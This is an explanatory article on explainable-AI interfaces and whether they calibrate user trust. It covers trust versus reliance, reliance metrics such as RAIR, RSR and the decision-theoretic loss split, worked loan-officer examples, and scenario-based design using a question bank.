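# Explanation interfaces for AI and user trust: scenario-based design, usability guidelines, and the evidence on whether explanations produce appropriate reliance

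## What is an explanation interface, and what would it mean for it to calibrate trust?

An explanation interface is the part of an AI system's screen or dialogue that shows the user why or how the system produced an output. Designers add one hoping that people will trust the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. The field that builds and tests these interfaces is called explainable AI, or XAI. Its methods for extracting reasons come from machine learning, and much of its vocabulary comes from an older branch of engineering psychology that studied how pilots and plant operators came to depend on automatic equipment.

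Suppose a loan officer at a bank opens an application from someone who earns £30,000 a year. A model trained on the bank's past customers has already scored it. The screen shows the word "reject" and, beneath it, a bar chart. The longest bar, for income, points towards rejection, as does a shorter one for existing debts. One bar points towards approval, because the applicant has never missed a payment. The officer reads the chart, looks through the file and decides.

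The word "reject" is AI advice, an output that a person may accept or turn down before making the final decision. The bar chart is the explanation interface. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 publications and found automation in two main roles. One is the decision aid, like the officer's, which gives the user information or a prompt that they can choose whether to follow. The other is automation that takes over the task, such as a self-driving car.

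*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a public demonstration that IBM built around much the same scene. A loan officer assesses a model's prediction and makes the final decision, using real applications for home-equity credit from a contest that the credit-scoring company FICO held in 2018. The best models in that contest were around 74 per cent accurate, so an officer using one would get wrong advice on about one application in four, and the word "reject" alone would not show her which advice was wrong.

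### Kinds of explanation

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat an explanation as an answer to a question and sort technical methods by the questions users ask. Four of these questions matter most to the loan officer.

| The officer's question | Kind of explanation | What the screen might show |
|---|---|---|
| Why "reject"? | Feature attribution | Bars for income and existing debts point towards rejection; the bar for payment record points towards approval. |
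| Why not "approve"? | Contrastive explanation | "The clean payment record counts for approval, but low income and existing debts outweigh it." |
| What would change it? | Counterfactual explanation | "With an income of £45,000, the recommendation would be 'approve'." |
| What happened in similar cases? | Example-based explanation | "Three past customers with similar files all defaulted." |

Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One common method, LIME, fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model for inputs similar to the one being explained, and the interface then displays the weights. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) presents the same idea in words and numbers instead of bars. In one of its mock loan refusals, existing debts had a score of minus 7.

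A why-not explanation starts from what the user expected. The officer had seen the clean payment record and was ready to approve, so she needs to learn what outweighed it. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) reports that designers commonly use feature attributions for why-not explanations too, so one bar chart may have to serve as both the why and the why-not explanation.

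The income figures in the third row come from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions without exposing a model's inner workings. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as one that names the variables and values behind a score, then gives other values for those variables that would have produced a different score, with everything else constant. Ideally, the values change as little as possible. Several counterfactuals can be true at once (a smaller loan might also have changed the decision), and the smallest change is not always the most useful, since it may involve something a person can't change, such as their age.

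Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual describes only what a belief or a score depends on, and that the belief may still be false. Their example is a person who believes someone is trustworthy because they are a Capricorn. Without the star sign, the person would not hold the belief, so the explanation is correct even though the belief is unfounded. This matters for trust because the officer can likewise learn exactly which income would have changed the recommendation without learning whether this applicant would have repaid.

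Example-based explanations compare the present customer with past ones. The IBM demonstration shows the applicant, Robert, beside James, Danielle and Franklin, who all defaulted. The table also scores each of the three from 0 to 1 for similarity to Robert. James scores 0.690, but Danielle scores only 0.114 and Franklin 0.108. Franklin, for example, had used 85 per cent of his revolving credit, while Robert had used 21 per cent. Without the scores, the evidence against Robert would look much stronger to the loan officer than it is.

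Other people involved with the same model need different explanations. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a rejected applicant who wants to know which few factors to improve before trying again, and a bank executive who wants assurance that the model's recommendations are reasonable in general. The executive needs a global explanation, which covers the whole model. The officer and the applicant need local explanations, which cover a single decision, but they use them for different purposes. Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactuals to help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it or get a better one next time. The officer has to judge whether the model's advice is right, and an explanation that serves the applicant well may be little help with that.

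### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

XAI researchers still take their definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on automation. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals, under conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability. The officer faces both, because she cannot know who will repay and a bad loan costs her employer money.

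Trust is the officer's attitude toward the system. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs, whatever people think of it. Reliance is observable behaviour, in this case whether the officer follows the advice. Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Many things can intervene along the way, so trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it.

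An officer may trust the model and still not use it, because the scoring system takes ten minutes to load and there is a queue at the desk. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. The officer may also trust the model but trust herself more. A trainee who doubts the model but doubts his own judgement more will probably follow the model's recommendation; Lee and See report that people with low self-confidence are more inclined to leave control to the machine. In *More Than Accuracy* (2020), an interview study on object-recognition systems, one participant would rely on a system but would not trust it. Many of the others saw no difference between the two, so people who report trust on a questionnaire may mean only that they would rely on the system.

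*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments that set out to measure trust. One measured it by how often people followed the machine's prediction, and the other by a survey scale. Researchers who confuse trust with reliance may wrongly conclude from the survey alone that people will rely on a system, or from the count alone that people trust it.

There is also a philosophical objection to using the word "trust" here, which is that we trust only what could betray us. A scoring model has no intentions, so on this view we can only rely on it, as we rely on a shelf. Wischnewski and colleagues accept the distinction but observe that users often treat automated systems as if they had intentions, and so come to trust them. Lee and See's definition avoids most of the dispute because it requires only an expectation of help under risk.

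### Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's actual trustworthiness. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal on a graph, with the machine's capability on one axis and the person's trust on the other. Trust above the line is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. As an example of overtrust, they cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who kept relying on a malfunctioning navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators distrusted automatic controllers and rejected them, losing much of the benefit.

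The matching faults in behaviour are over-reliance, accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance, rejecting AI advice that is right. A loan officer who turns away a sound applicant because the AI advised it has over-relied. If she lends despite a correct warning and the borrower defaults, she has under-relied. Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because the user can tell the difference.

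That last condition rules out luck, but we also need to rule out coincidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person and a machine may agree only because they reached the same answer separately. If the officer had decided to refuse the loan before she looked at the screen, her refusal is not evidence of reliance. Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, and they note that writers often confuse it with appropriate reliance.

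### The average and the single case

A person can know exactly how accurate a system is overall and still be unable to tell whether a particular recommendation is right. For a hundred applications, a model as accurate as the best FICO entries would give 74 right recommendations and 26 wrong ones. If the only options are to approve or reject, overruling a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision.

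One officer correctly believes that the model is right about three times in four. She can't tell which recommendations are wrong, so she follows all of them. Her trust is well calibrated throughout, but she over-relies 26 times and makes 74 correct decisions.

A second officer holds the same correct belief and tries to act on it by following 74 recommendations and overruling 26, chosen at random. On average he will follow about 55 of the right recommendations and overrule about 7 of the wrong ones. That makes roughly 62 correct decisions, fewer than the colleague who followed every recommendation.

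A third officer also follows the AI in 74 cases and overrules it in 26, but she follows it only when it is correct and overrules it only when it is wrong, so she gets every case right. She accepts advice at the same rate as the second officer, so the rate alone is not enough to tell who is relying on the AI appropriately. Unlike him, she shows discrimination, the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, which is different from a general readiness to accept it.

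Lee and See anticipated much of this. Besides calibration, they ask for resolution, meaning that trust should change by as much as the machine's capability changes, and temporal specificity, meaning that trust should follow capability from moment to moment and not just over the long run. They also mention the argument that relying on imperfect automation can be reasonable even though some errors will get through. The first officer, for example, is hardly careless, since accepting everything is her best policy given what she knows. Her over-reliance is a fault in the joint performance of officer and system, and only better information about individual cases could fix it.

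An interface can fairly easily help users set their average level of trust by showing the model's accuracy next to its recommendation. Lee and See call this information about performance. An explanation adds information about process, meaning how the system arrives at its outputs, which varies from one application to the next, unlike the accuracy figure. Lee and See doubted that making such information available would be enough. It also has to suit the way people come to trust things, through analogy and feeling as well as analysis.

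### What the DARPA programme set out to do

The hope that explanations would supply this help became official policy in 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, issued a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. DARPA asked for techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The resulting programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Two years in, Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* described eleven teams working on explainable models and interfaces for them, and a twelfth working on the psychology of explanation.

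The programme's typical user was an intelligence analyst whose software flags items of interest in large amounts of data and often raises false alarms. The analyst must decide which flags to pursue, much as the officer must decide which rejections to uphold. Gunning and Aha list the questions such a user cannot answer with an ordinary system, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?". Both questions are easier to answer for the kinds of case in which the system tends to do badly than for the particular case on the screen.

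The programme also theorised that explanations improve the user's mental model, or working picture of how the system behaves, and that a better mental model leads to better decisions and appropriate trust. To test this, DARPA planned experiments in which people would do the same task with full explanations, partial explanations and no explanations, as well as with a control system that could not produce explanations.

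If the bars reflect what drove the output and do not merely look convincing, the theory predicts that the chart will help the loan officer judge when to overrule the system. For example, she sees a long bar for existing debts, remembers a letter in the file showing that the applicant cleared those debts last month, and approves the loan. On the next application, the bars fit everything she knows, and she lets the rejection stand. Across 100 files, she should overrule more of the 26 wrong recommendations than she did without the chart, and no more of the 74 right ones. If the chart only made her more willing to agree with the system, she would accept more of both.

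## How do researchers measure appropriate reliance?

To test whether a chart helps the loan officer spot bad recommendations or only makes her more willing to agree, researchers might ask how much she trusts the system, record how often she agrees with it, or check how many of her final decisions are right. All three measures can rise without her getting any better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers have also never settled on one measure, so it's hard to compare results across studies.

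### Trust questionnaires

A typical questionnaire asks people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used that statement in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* and averaged the ratings of four such items. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 publications and found 16 studies that used an established questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale. Other researchers used a single question of their own, which interrupts people less but measures trust less reliably.

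A trust rating of 5 out of 7 means little by itself, because points on a rating scale can't be converted into percentages of correct recommendations. Most researchers therefore compare groups. They call trust calibrated if people who used a 90 per cent accurate system report more trust than people who used a 60 per cent accurate one. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this comparison only ranks the groups, and both may trust their system far too much. Some researchers instead vary the system's reliability and check whether a person's ratings change with it, but large changes may be an overreaction.

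Other researchers compare behaviour with an ideal instead of using ratings. In one experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, people searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand images over to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images people should delegate at each level of the aid's reliability. Even with this measure, someone may delegate too much simply to save effort.

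Questionnaire scores predict behaviour only loosely, so a study of reliance has to record what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.425 between questionnaire scores and following AI advice.

### Agreement, switching and accuracy

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, so it counts a match as reliance even when the officer would have made the same decision without the AI. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the officer changed her answer to the AI's.

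For numerical answers, researchers can use a third measure, weight of advice, which divides how far a person moved towards the advice by the gap between their first answer and the advice. An officer who thinks an applicant can repay £200 a month, sees a recommendation of £300 and settles on £250 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that weight of advice is the only one of these measures that extends to answers that aren't discrete choices.

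None of these three measures depends on whether the AI's advice was right. A higher switch rate is good if the AI was correct in the disputed cases and bad if it wasn't. Final accuracy does account for correctness, but it doesn't show how people reached their answers.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, illustrate this with a hypothetical AI that is right 70 per cent of the time. Over 100 cases, people who follow half its recommendations without being able to tell which are right will get about 50 cases right. Two new interfaces could each raise that figure to 60 in different ways. With the first, people follow only 30 recommendations, all of them right, and overrule the other 70, including 40 that were also right. With the second, they follow 90 recommendations and overrule 10 that were right. Measured by accuracy alone, the two interfaces would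 look equally good, even though users of the first correct all 30 of the AI's errors and users of the second correct none.

### Deciding twice

To see how advice changed a person's decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. Most now use a two-step protocol, in which the participant answers, sees the advice and answers again. The design comes from psychological research on human advisers. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, gave people the plain text of a hotel review and asked whether it was genuine or fake. Participants then saw the AI's prediction, with or without an explanation, and could revise their answer.

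When participants see the AI's advice together with the case, researchers have no record of their initial answers and can't tell whether they relied on the advice or would have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues think this difference matters ethically as well as statistically, because the AI has led an officer into error only if she would have decided correctly without it.

The two-step protocol has its own drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues, who prefer to study advice that arrives with the case, point out that in many workplaces nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the AI's advice. They also warn of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already given. An officer who has already chosen "approve" may resist a correct "reject" that she would have accepted had she seen it from the start. Anchoring would make people look worse at accepting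 good advice, and better at resisting bad advice, than they are at work. Tejeda and colleagues, whose work Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyse, tried to avoid the dilemma by using a cognitive model to infer people's reliance from their final answers alone. This method replaces the missing first answer with an estimate, whose accuracy depends on the model.

### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues use the two answers to calculate two measures. They set aside every case where the person's first answer matched the AI's, to exclude coincidental agreement, and divide the remaining cases into two groups.

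Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right:

**RAIR = Σ CAIRᵢ / Σ CAᵢ**

For each case *i*, CAᵢ is 1 if the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and 0 otherwise. CAIRᵢ is 1 if CAᵢ is 1 and the final answer was right. RAIR is therefore the share of cases with CAᵢ = 1 in which the person switched to the right answer.

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong:

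**RSR = Σ CSRᵢ / Σ IAᵢ**

Here IAᵢ is 1 if the first answer was right and the advice wrong, and CSRᵢ is 1 if the person also kept the right answer. Both measures run from 0 to 1. A person who scored 1 on both would accept every useful correction and reject all misleading advice. Schemmer and colleagues consider this a theoretical limit because some AI errors are random and nobody can learn to spot them.

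The two numbers have to appear together. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports higher RAIR when explanations included examples than when they showed only features, but also lower RSR than with no explanation at all. The RAIR result alone would look like a success. (In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, explanations raised RAIR and left RSR statistically unchanged.)

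### One hundred loan applications

Suppose an officer reviews 100 old applications, each with two possible answers and an outcome the researchers know. Before she sees any advice, she and the AI are both right in 50 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the AI is right in 30 cases, and only she is right in the other 10. She would score 60 alone, and the AI scores 80. If she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it, the interface can affect only the 40 cases where they disagree.

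| | Interface A | Interface B | Interface C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice she follows (of 30) | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| Wrong advice she follows (of 10) | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Agreement rate | 84% | 92% | 86% |
| Switch rate | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| RAIR | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| RSR | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Final accuracy | 72 | 76 | 82 |

With interface A, she follows 60 per cent of the right advice and 60 per cent of the wrong advice. With B, both figures are 80 per cent. Her discrimination is zero with both interfaces, because she follows right and wrong advice equally often. She still gets four more cases right with B, because the AI is right in three out of four disagreements, so following it more often improves her accuracy on average.

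If she follows a share *p* of the disputed recommendations without telling correct ones from wrong ones, she gets 60 + 20*p* cases right. Her best score is 80, when she follows all of them, and the AI scores the same without her. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, for any AI that does better than chance on tasks with two possible answers, the expected accuracy of people who can't tell good advice from bad rises linearly as they follow more of it, but never exceeds the AI's accuracy. The improvement from A to B is therefore a step towards letting the AI decide without the officer.

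With interface C, she follows 80 per cent of the right advice and only 20 per cent of the wrong advice, and she does better than the AI. The sum of RAIR and RSR shows whether a person can tell right advice from wrong. It is exactly 1 when she follows both at the same rate, as with A and B, and more than 1 when she can tell them apart. For C the sum is 1.6.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of input. Explanations raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when they saw the advice broken down. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without (40.0 per cent), and the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns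 against treating the higher score as evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong.

If researchers skipped the first answer in the same 100 cases, they would see only how often the officer ended up agreeing with the AI. With interface A, she ends up agreeing with 68 of the AI's 80 right recommendations (85 per cent) and 16 of its 20 wrong ones (80 per cent). With B, the figures are 92.5 and 90 per cent. She would seem able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones to some extent with both interfaces, and more so with A, but the difference comes entirely from what she knew before she looked at the screen.

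RAIR and RSR also don't account for how common each kind of case is. If the officer followed 18 of the 30 right recommendations and rejected all 10 wrong ones, her RAIR and RSR would sum to 1.6, the same as with C, but she would get only 78 cases right, fewer than the AI. The measures also leave out cases where she and the AI were both wrong. With perfect scores on both, she would still get those 10 cases wrong, and her scores would be the same if there were 40.

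Schemmer and colleagues address part of this by adding a separate test. They count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either alone, which is called complementary performance. Only interface C passes this test. But the test makes appropriate reliance depend heavily on the AI. An officer with the same habits could pass with a mediocre model and fail with an excellent one that left her little to correct.

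A more basic objection is that all these measures judge a decision by its outcome. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance and say that researchers use "appropriate reliance" for both. On the outcome-graded view, the officer errs whenever she accepts advice that proves wrong, whereas on the strategy-graded view, what matters is whether following the advice was sensible given what she could expect at the time. If she cannot tell the disputed cases apart, her best strategy is to follow the AI in all 40, even though this gives her an RSR of zero.

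### Three views of the same behaviour

Each case in a two-step experiment has a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer. Each of these can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis describe how three groups of researchers label them.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
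|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
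| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Under the traditional view, researchers check only whether the final answer is right. They attribute a wrong answer to over-reliance if the advice was wrong and to under-reliance if the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view uses four countable outcomes. Cabitza and colleagues' dominance view concerns whether the technology's influence on people helps or harms them, which matters most in high-stakes work such as medicine.

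In the top row, the officer and the AI make the same mistake independently. This counts as over-reliance under the traditional view, although the advice did not change the officer's decision. With interface C, the traditional count of over-reliance is 12 cases, and the appropriateness count is 2. A reader who saw only the word "over-reliance" in two abstracts could easily think that identical experiments had produced contradictory results.

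In the fourth row, an officer corrects her mistake after good advice, which is what designers hope for, but in the dominance view this counts as "beneficial over-reliance". The label makes sense if the subject is how far technology sways people, but over-reliance ordinarily means accepting bad advice. The appropriateness view has a gap in the second row, where the person and the AI both start out wrong and the person ends up right. Schemmer and colleagues class this as collaboration and leave it out. An explanation that exposed a shared mistake would produce this outcome, but neither RAIR nor RSR would include it.

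Raees and Papangelis searched for studies published since 2018 and narrowed 729 results to 22 that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten studies took the traditional view, ten took the appropriateness view, and two took the dominance view. The most common measure was final accuracy, which 16 studies used. Twenty studies used a two-step protocol.

The participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online, and in nearly half the studies the task was unrelated to their expertise. Novices may have no knowledge to check the advice against, so low RSR in these studies may reflect the choice of participants as much as the interface. Seven studies used a simulated AI instead of a working model. Simulation lets researchers control when the advice is wrong, but invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a real model makes.

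### Separating the rate of reliance from discrimination

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two problems, relying on the AI at the wrong overall rate and relying on it in the wrong cases. They point out that this definition can lead to contradictory conclusions. When a person with AI advice does worse than the AI alone, she seems to have followed it too little. But when researchers go through the same cases one by one, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests she followed it too much.

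They define the reliance level as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer, given that it differed from her own:

**γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)**

This is the switch rate under another name. They then compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who knows how the cases, the person's answers and the AI's answers relate statistically and picks whichever of the two answers has the better expected payoff. The comparison uses four scores:

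- R₀, the baseline, is what one would score by always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- R, the benchmark, is what the rational decision-maker would score by choosing case by case.
- Rᵐ is the best the rational decision-maker could do if she had to follow the AI at the same rate as the real person.
- The last is the real person's actual score.

The shortfall between the benchmark and the actual score then splits in two:

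**Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)**

**Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − actual score) / (R − R₀)**

In the loan example, R₀ is 80. If the files contain enough information to settle every disagreement correctly, R is 90, and the rational decision-maker follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, a reliance level of 75 per cent. With interface A, the officer follows the AI in 24. The highest possible score at that level of reliance is 84, which the officer would reach if the AI were right in all 24 cases. The same reasoning gives 88 for B and 86 for C.

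| | Interface A | Interface B | Interface C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| Best score at that level (Rᵐ) | 84 | 88 | 86 |
| Actual score | 72 | 76 | 82 |
| Lost through the wrong rate | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Lost through poor discrimination | 12 | 12 | 4 |

These losses are measured in cases. Dividing them by 10, the difference between the baseline and the benchmark, gives Guo and colleagues' measures. B does better than A entirely because its rate is better. C's rate is slightly worse than B's, but C does better overall because the officer loses far less through poor discrimination.

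Two definitions of over-reliance classify the officer's behaviour with interface A in opposite ways. She agrees with the AI in 84 per cent of all cases, which Schoeffer and colleagues would call over-reliance because the AI is only 80 per cent accurate. By Guo and colleagues' definition she under-relies, because she follows the AI in 60 per cent of disagreements when 75 per cent would be best. The 10 mistakes she shares with the AI count towards the 84 per cent but not the 60 per cent.

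Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs, so a bad loan can count for more than a lost customer, whereas RAIR and RSR weight every case equally. RAIR and RSR also don't distinguish a near toss-up, where either choice was reasonable, from a case where the person followed the AI even though it was very likely to be wrong.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, separating the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely from that lost by following it in the wrong cases. This changed the explanation for the results. In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original paper suggested that explanations had not helped because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI too often, but find that this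 reduced performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so teaching people to trust the AI less would have improved performance by almost nothing.

In another, Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained little from also using their judgments. Participants could hardly have beaten the AI, whatever explanation they saw.

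The method's weak point is its benchmark, because nobody knows how well an ideal reasoner could do with a given set of files. When the cases are texts, almost every one is unique, so researchers can't observe how often the AI errs on cases like it. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound on ideal performance. For the upper bound, they treat the observed results as fully predictable, which overstates what is possible. For the lower bound, they group similar cases together and discard the finer detail. Their main results use the upper bound, though they report that the lower one supports the same conclusions.

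The choice can matter a great deal. My figure of 90 for the loan example is an upper bound of this kind.

If the 10 applications on which only the officer was right were indistinguishable from the 30 on which only the AI was right, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time, and the benchmark would fall to 80. The officer with interface B, who was over-relying at 80 per cent under the earlier benchmark, would now be under-relying and would have no discrimination loss. The score of 82 with interface C rules out this possibility here, but an experiment without a score above 80 could not.

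The framework also shares some limits of the two-step protocol. It requires a first answer from the person and then allows only a choice between that answer and the AI's, so it gives no credit for correcting a mistake that both made. The rational decision-maker also gains nothing from explanations, because Guo and colleagues assume that an explanation contains only information that such a person would already have extracted from the case and the recommendation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) extends the decision-theoretic approach to explanations and estimates how much they could in theory improve performance on a particular task.

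### When the advice is a conversation

All of these measures assume that the AI gives one answer, which is right or wrong, and that the person accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that each part of this assumption fails for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A user may talk with a chatbot for twenty minutes, and its early suggestions may shape how she frames the problem long before she decides anything. She may accept one paragraph and rewrite the next. If she is persuaded by its argument but rejects its recommendation, it isn't clear whether she has relied on it.

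For written work, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final version, by counting edits or comparing meaning sentence by sentence. They also propose recording whether people check sources, and planting errors in controlled studies to see whether people rely on the output less when it is wrong. Planting errors follows the same logic as RAIR and RSR, since the researchers know which advice is bad.

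Planted errors are harder to use when someone asks for career or relationship advice, where there may be no correct answer. For those uses, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its results, if necessary days or weeks later. A person would have over-relied if they relied on the model and didn't get the outcome they wanted. The objection to outcome-graded measures is stronger here, because someone who takes sound advice to accept a job, then loses it when the company fails a month later, would count as having over-relied.

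## How does scenario-based design decide what an AI system should explain?

Scenario-based design starts with a story about the person who will use the system, and designers use the story to work out what that person will need to know. They have to decide what an explanation should cover before researchers can measure how people rely on it. For example, a loan officer's screen might have room for only one or two answers. Without a scenario, a bank could fill the screen with whatever its software already produces, usually a chart of feature weights, and never learn whether the chart answers a question she has.

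Scenario-based design comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, who did much to develop the method in the 1990s, used "scenario" for a short story about someone using a system, often one that nobody had built yet. It includes a setting, an actor with a goal and a series of events. In *Five reasons for scenario-based design* (2000), Carroll argued that a scenario is concrete enough to criticise but easy to rewrite, and that people who share no technical vocabulary can discuss it.

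Once designers have a story, they do what Carroll and Rosson called claims analysis. They list the likely benefits and harms of each feature that matters in the story. The loan officer's bar chart might help by drawing her attention to the bar for existing debts, which she can check against the letter in the file. But it might also make a wrong "reject" look carefully reasoned, and it would slow her down on a busy afternoon. The designers then change the feature to keep the benefits and remove some of the harms, and rewrite the story around the new version. Each listed benefit or harm is a guess about how people will behave, which someone still has to check.

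### Explainability scenarios

Christine Wolf, a researcher at IBM, applied scenario-based design to explainable AI in *Explainability Scenarios* (2019). An explainability scenario is a short story about a person using a planned AI system, written to find out what will need explaining, to whom and when. Liao and colleagues describe it as a way to establish "what people might need to understand about AI systems" early in development. Müller-Birn, Tebbe and colleagues (2021) extended Wolf's idea to medical data in *Situated Case Studies for a Human-Centered Design of Explanation User Interfaces*. They contrast this approach with starting from the available explanation methods and asking what each can explain.

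Wolf's case study was about monitoring older people who live at home. Such systems use sensors to follow a person's routine and alert someone when it changes. *Designing Accessible, Explainable AI (XAI) Experiences*, A11y Paradise's review of a later paper on the subject, lists the older person, their adult children and healthcare providers among the people who may depend on the same alert. The older person may mainly want to know what the sensors report and who sees it. A son or daughter has to decide whether to visit that night, and a nurse may care more about a change over several weeks.

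### A worked example

An invented case in the same setting shows how the method works. Margaret is 82 and lives alone, with motion sensors in every room. At 2.40 one morning her daughter Helen, who lives forty minutes away, gets a message: "Unusual night-time activity. Please check on Margaret." Helen calls, but Margaret doesn't answer because she takes her hearing aids out at night. Helen has to decide whether to drive over. Margaret fell last winter and lay on the floor for hours, but Helen has made the trip twice this month for nothing.

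The designers need two endings to the story to find out whether an explanation helps Helen judge the alert. In one, Margaret has an infection and keeps getting up, unsteady on her feet. In the other, Margaret is asleep and the sensors have picked up her sister, who is staying for the week. Helen knows about the visit, but the software has no information about it.

The designers now go through the story and mark each point where Helen might hesitate. They turn each doubt into a question and look for an explanation that would answer it.

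| Helen's doubt | Her question | Type of question | What the phone might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can't see what the sensors noticed. | Why did I get this alert? | Why | "Seven trips between bedroom and kitchen since midnight. Usual number: one." |
| Margaret was restless on Sunday too. | Why was there no alert on Sunday? | Why not | "Sunday: three trips, no alert." |
| Her aunt is staying. | What did the system learn the routine from? | Input | "Motion sensors, which can't tell who is moving." |
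| She has had two wasted journeys. | How often are these alerts false alarms? | Performance | "14 of the last 20 night-time alerts needed no action." |

The nine types come from the question bank that Liao and colleagues published in 2020. Three are the loan officer's "why", "why not" and "what would change it?" (listed in the bank as "how to be that"). Three more are about the system's training data (input), output and performance. The last three are "how" (the logic of the whole model), "what if" (what a given change would do) and "how to still be this" (how much could change without affecting the result).

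To build the bank, Liao and colleagues first listed the explanation methods available from existing algorithms and wrote questions that those methods could answer. They then interviewed 20 designers and user researchers who worked on AI products at IBM. The interviews produced 170 questions that users had asked or might ask, and 124 of them fitted the nine types. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 that had no general application, such as a request for an article summary. They derived five new forms of question from the remaining 24, which covered topics such as how the system changes over time, what its terms mean and how it has worked out for other people.

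A designer can use the bank as a checklist. Helen's story might never have prompted anyone to ask about training data, but that question matters most if her aunt is in the kitchen.

Liao and colleagues pair users' questions with explanation methods, and often more than one method fits a question. For "why not", for instance, the system can contrast features or show a similar case that had a different outcome. An engineer has to say which of these the model can support. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned this pairing into a full design process and tried it with a team whose system predicts adverse events in healthcare. Starting from the user's question lets designers and engineers discuss both what the user wants to know and what it would take to compute an answer.

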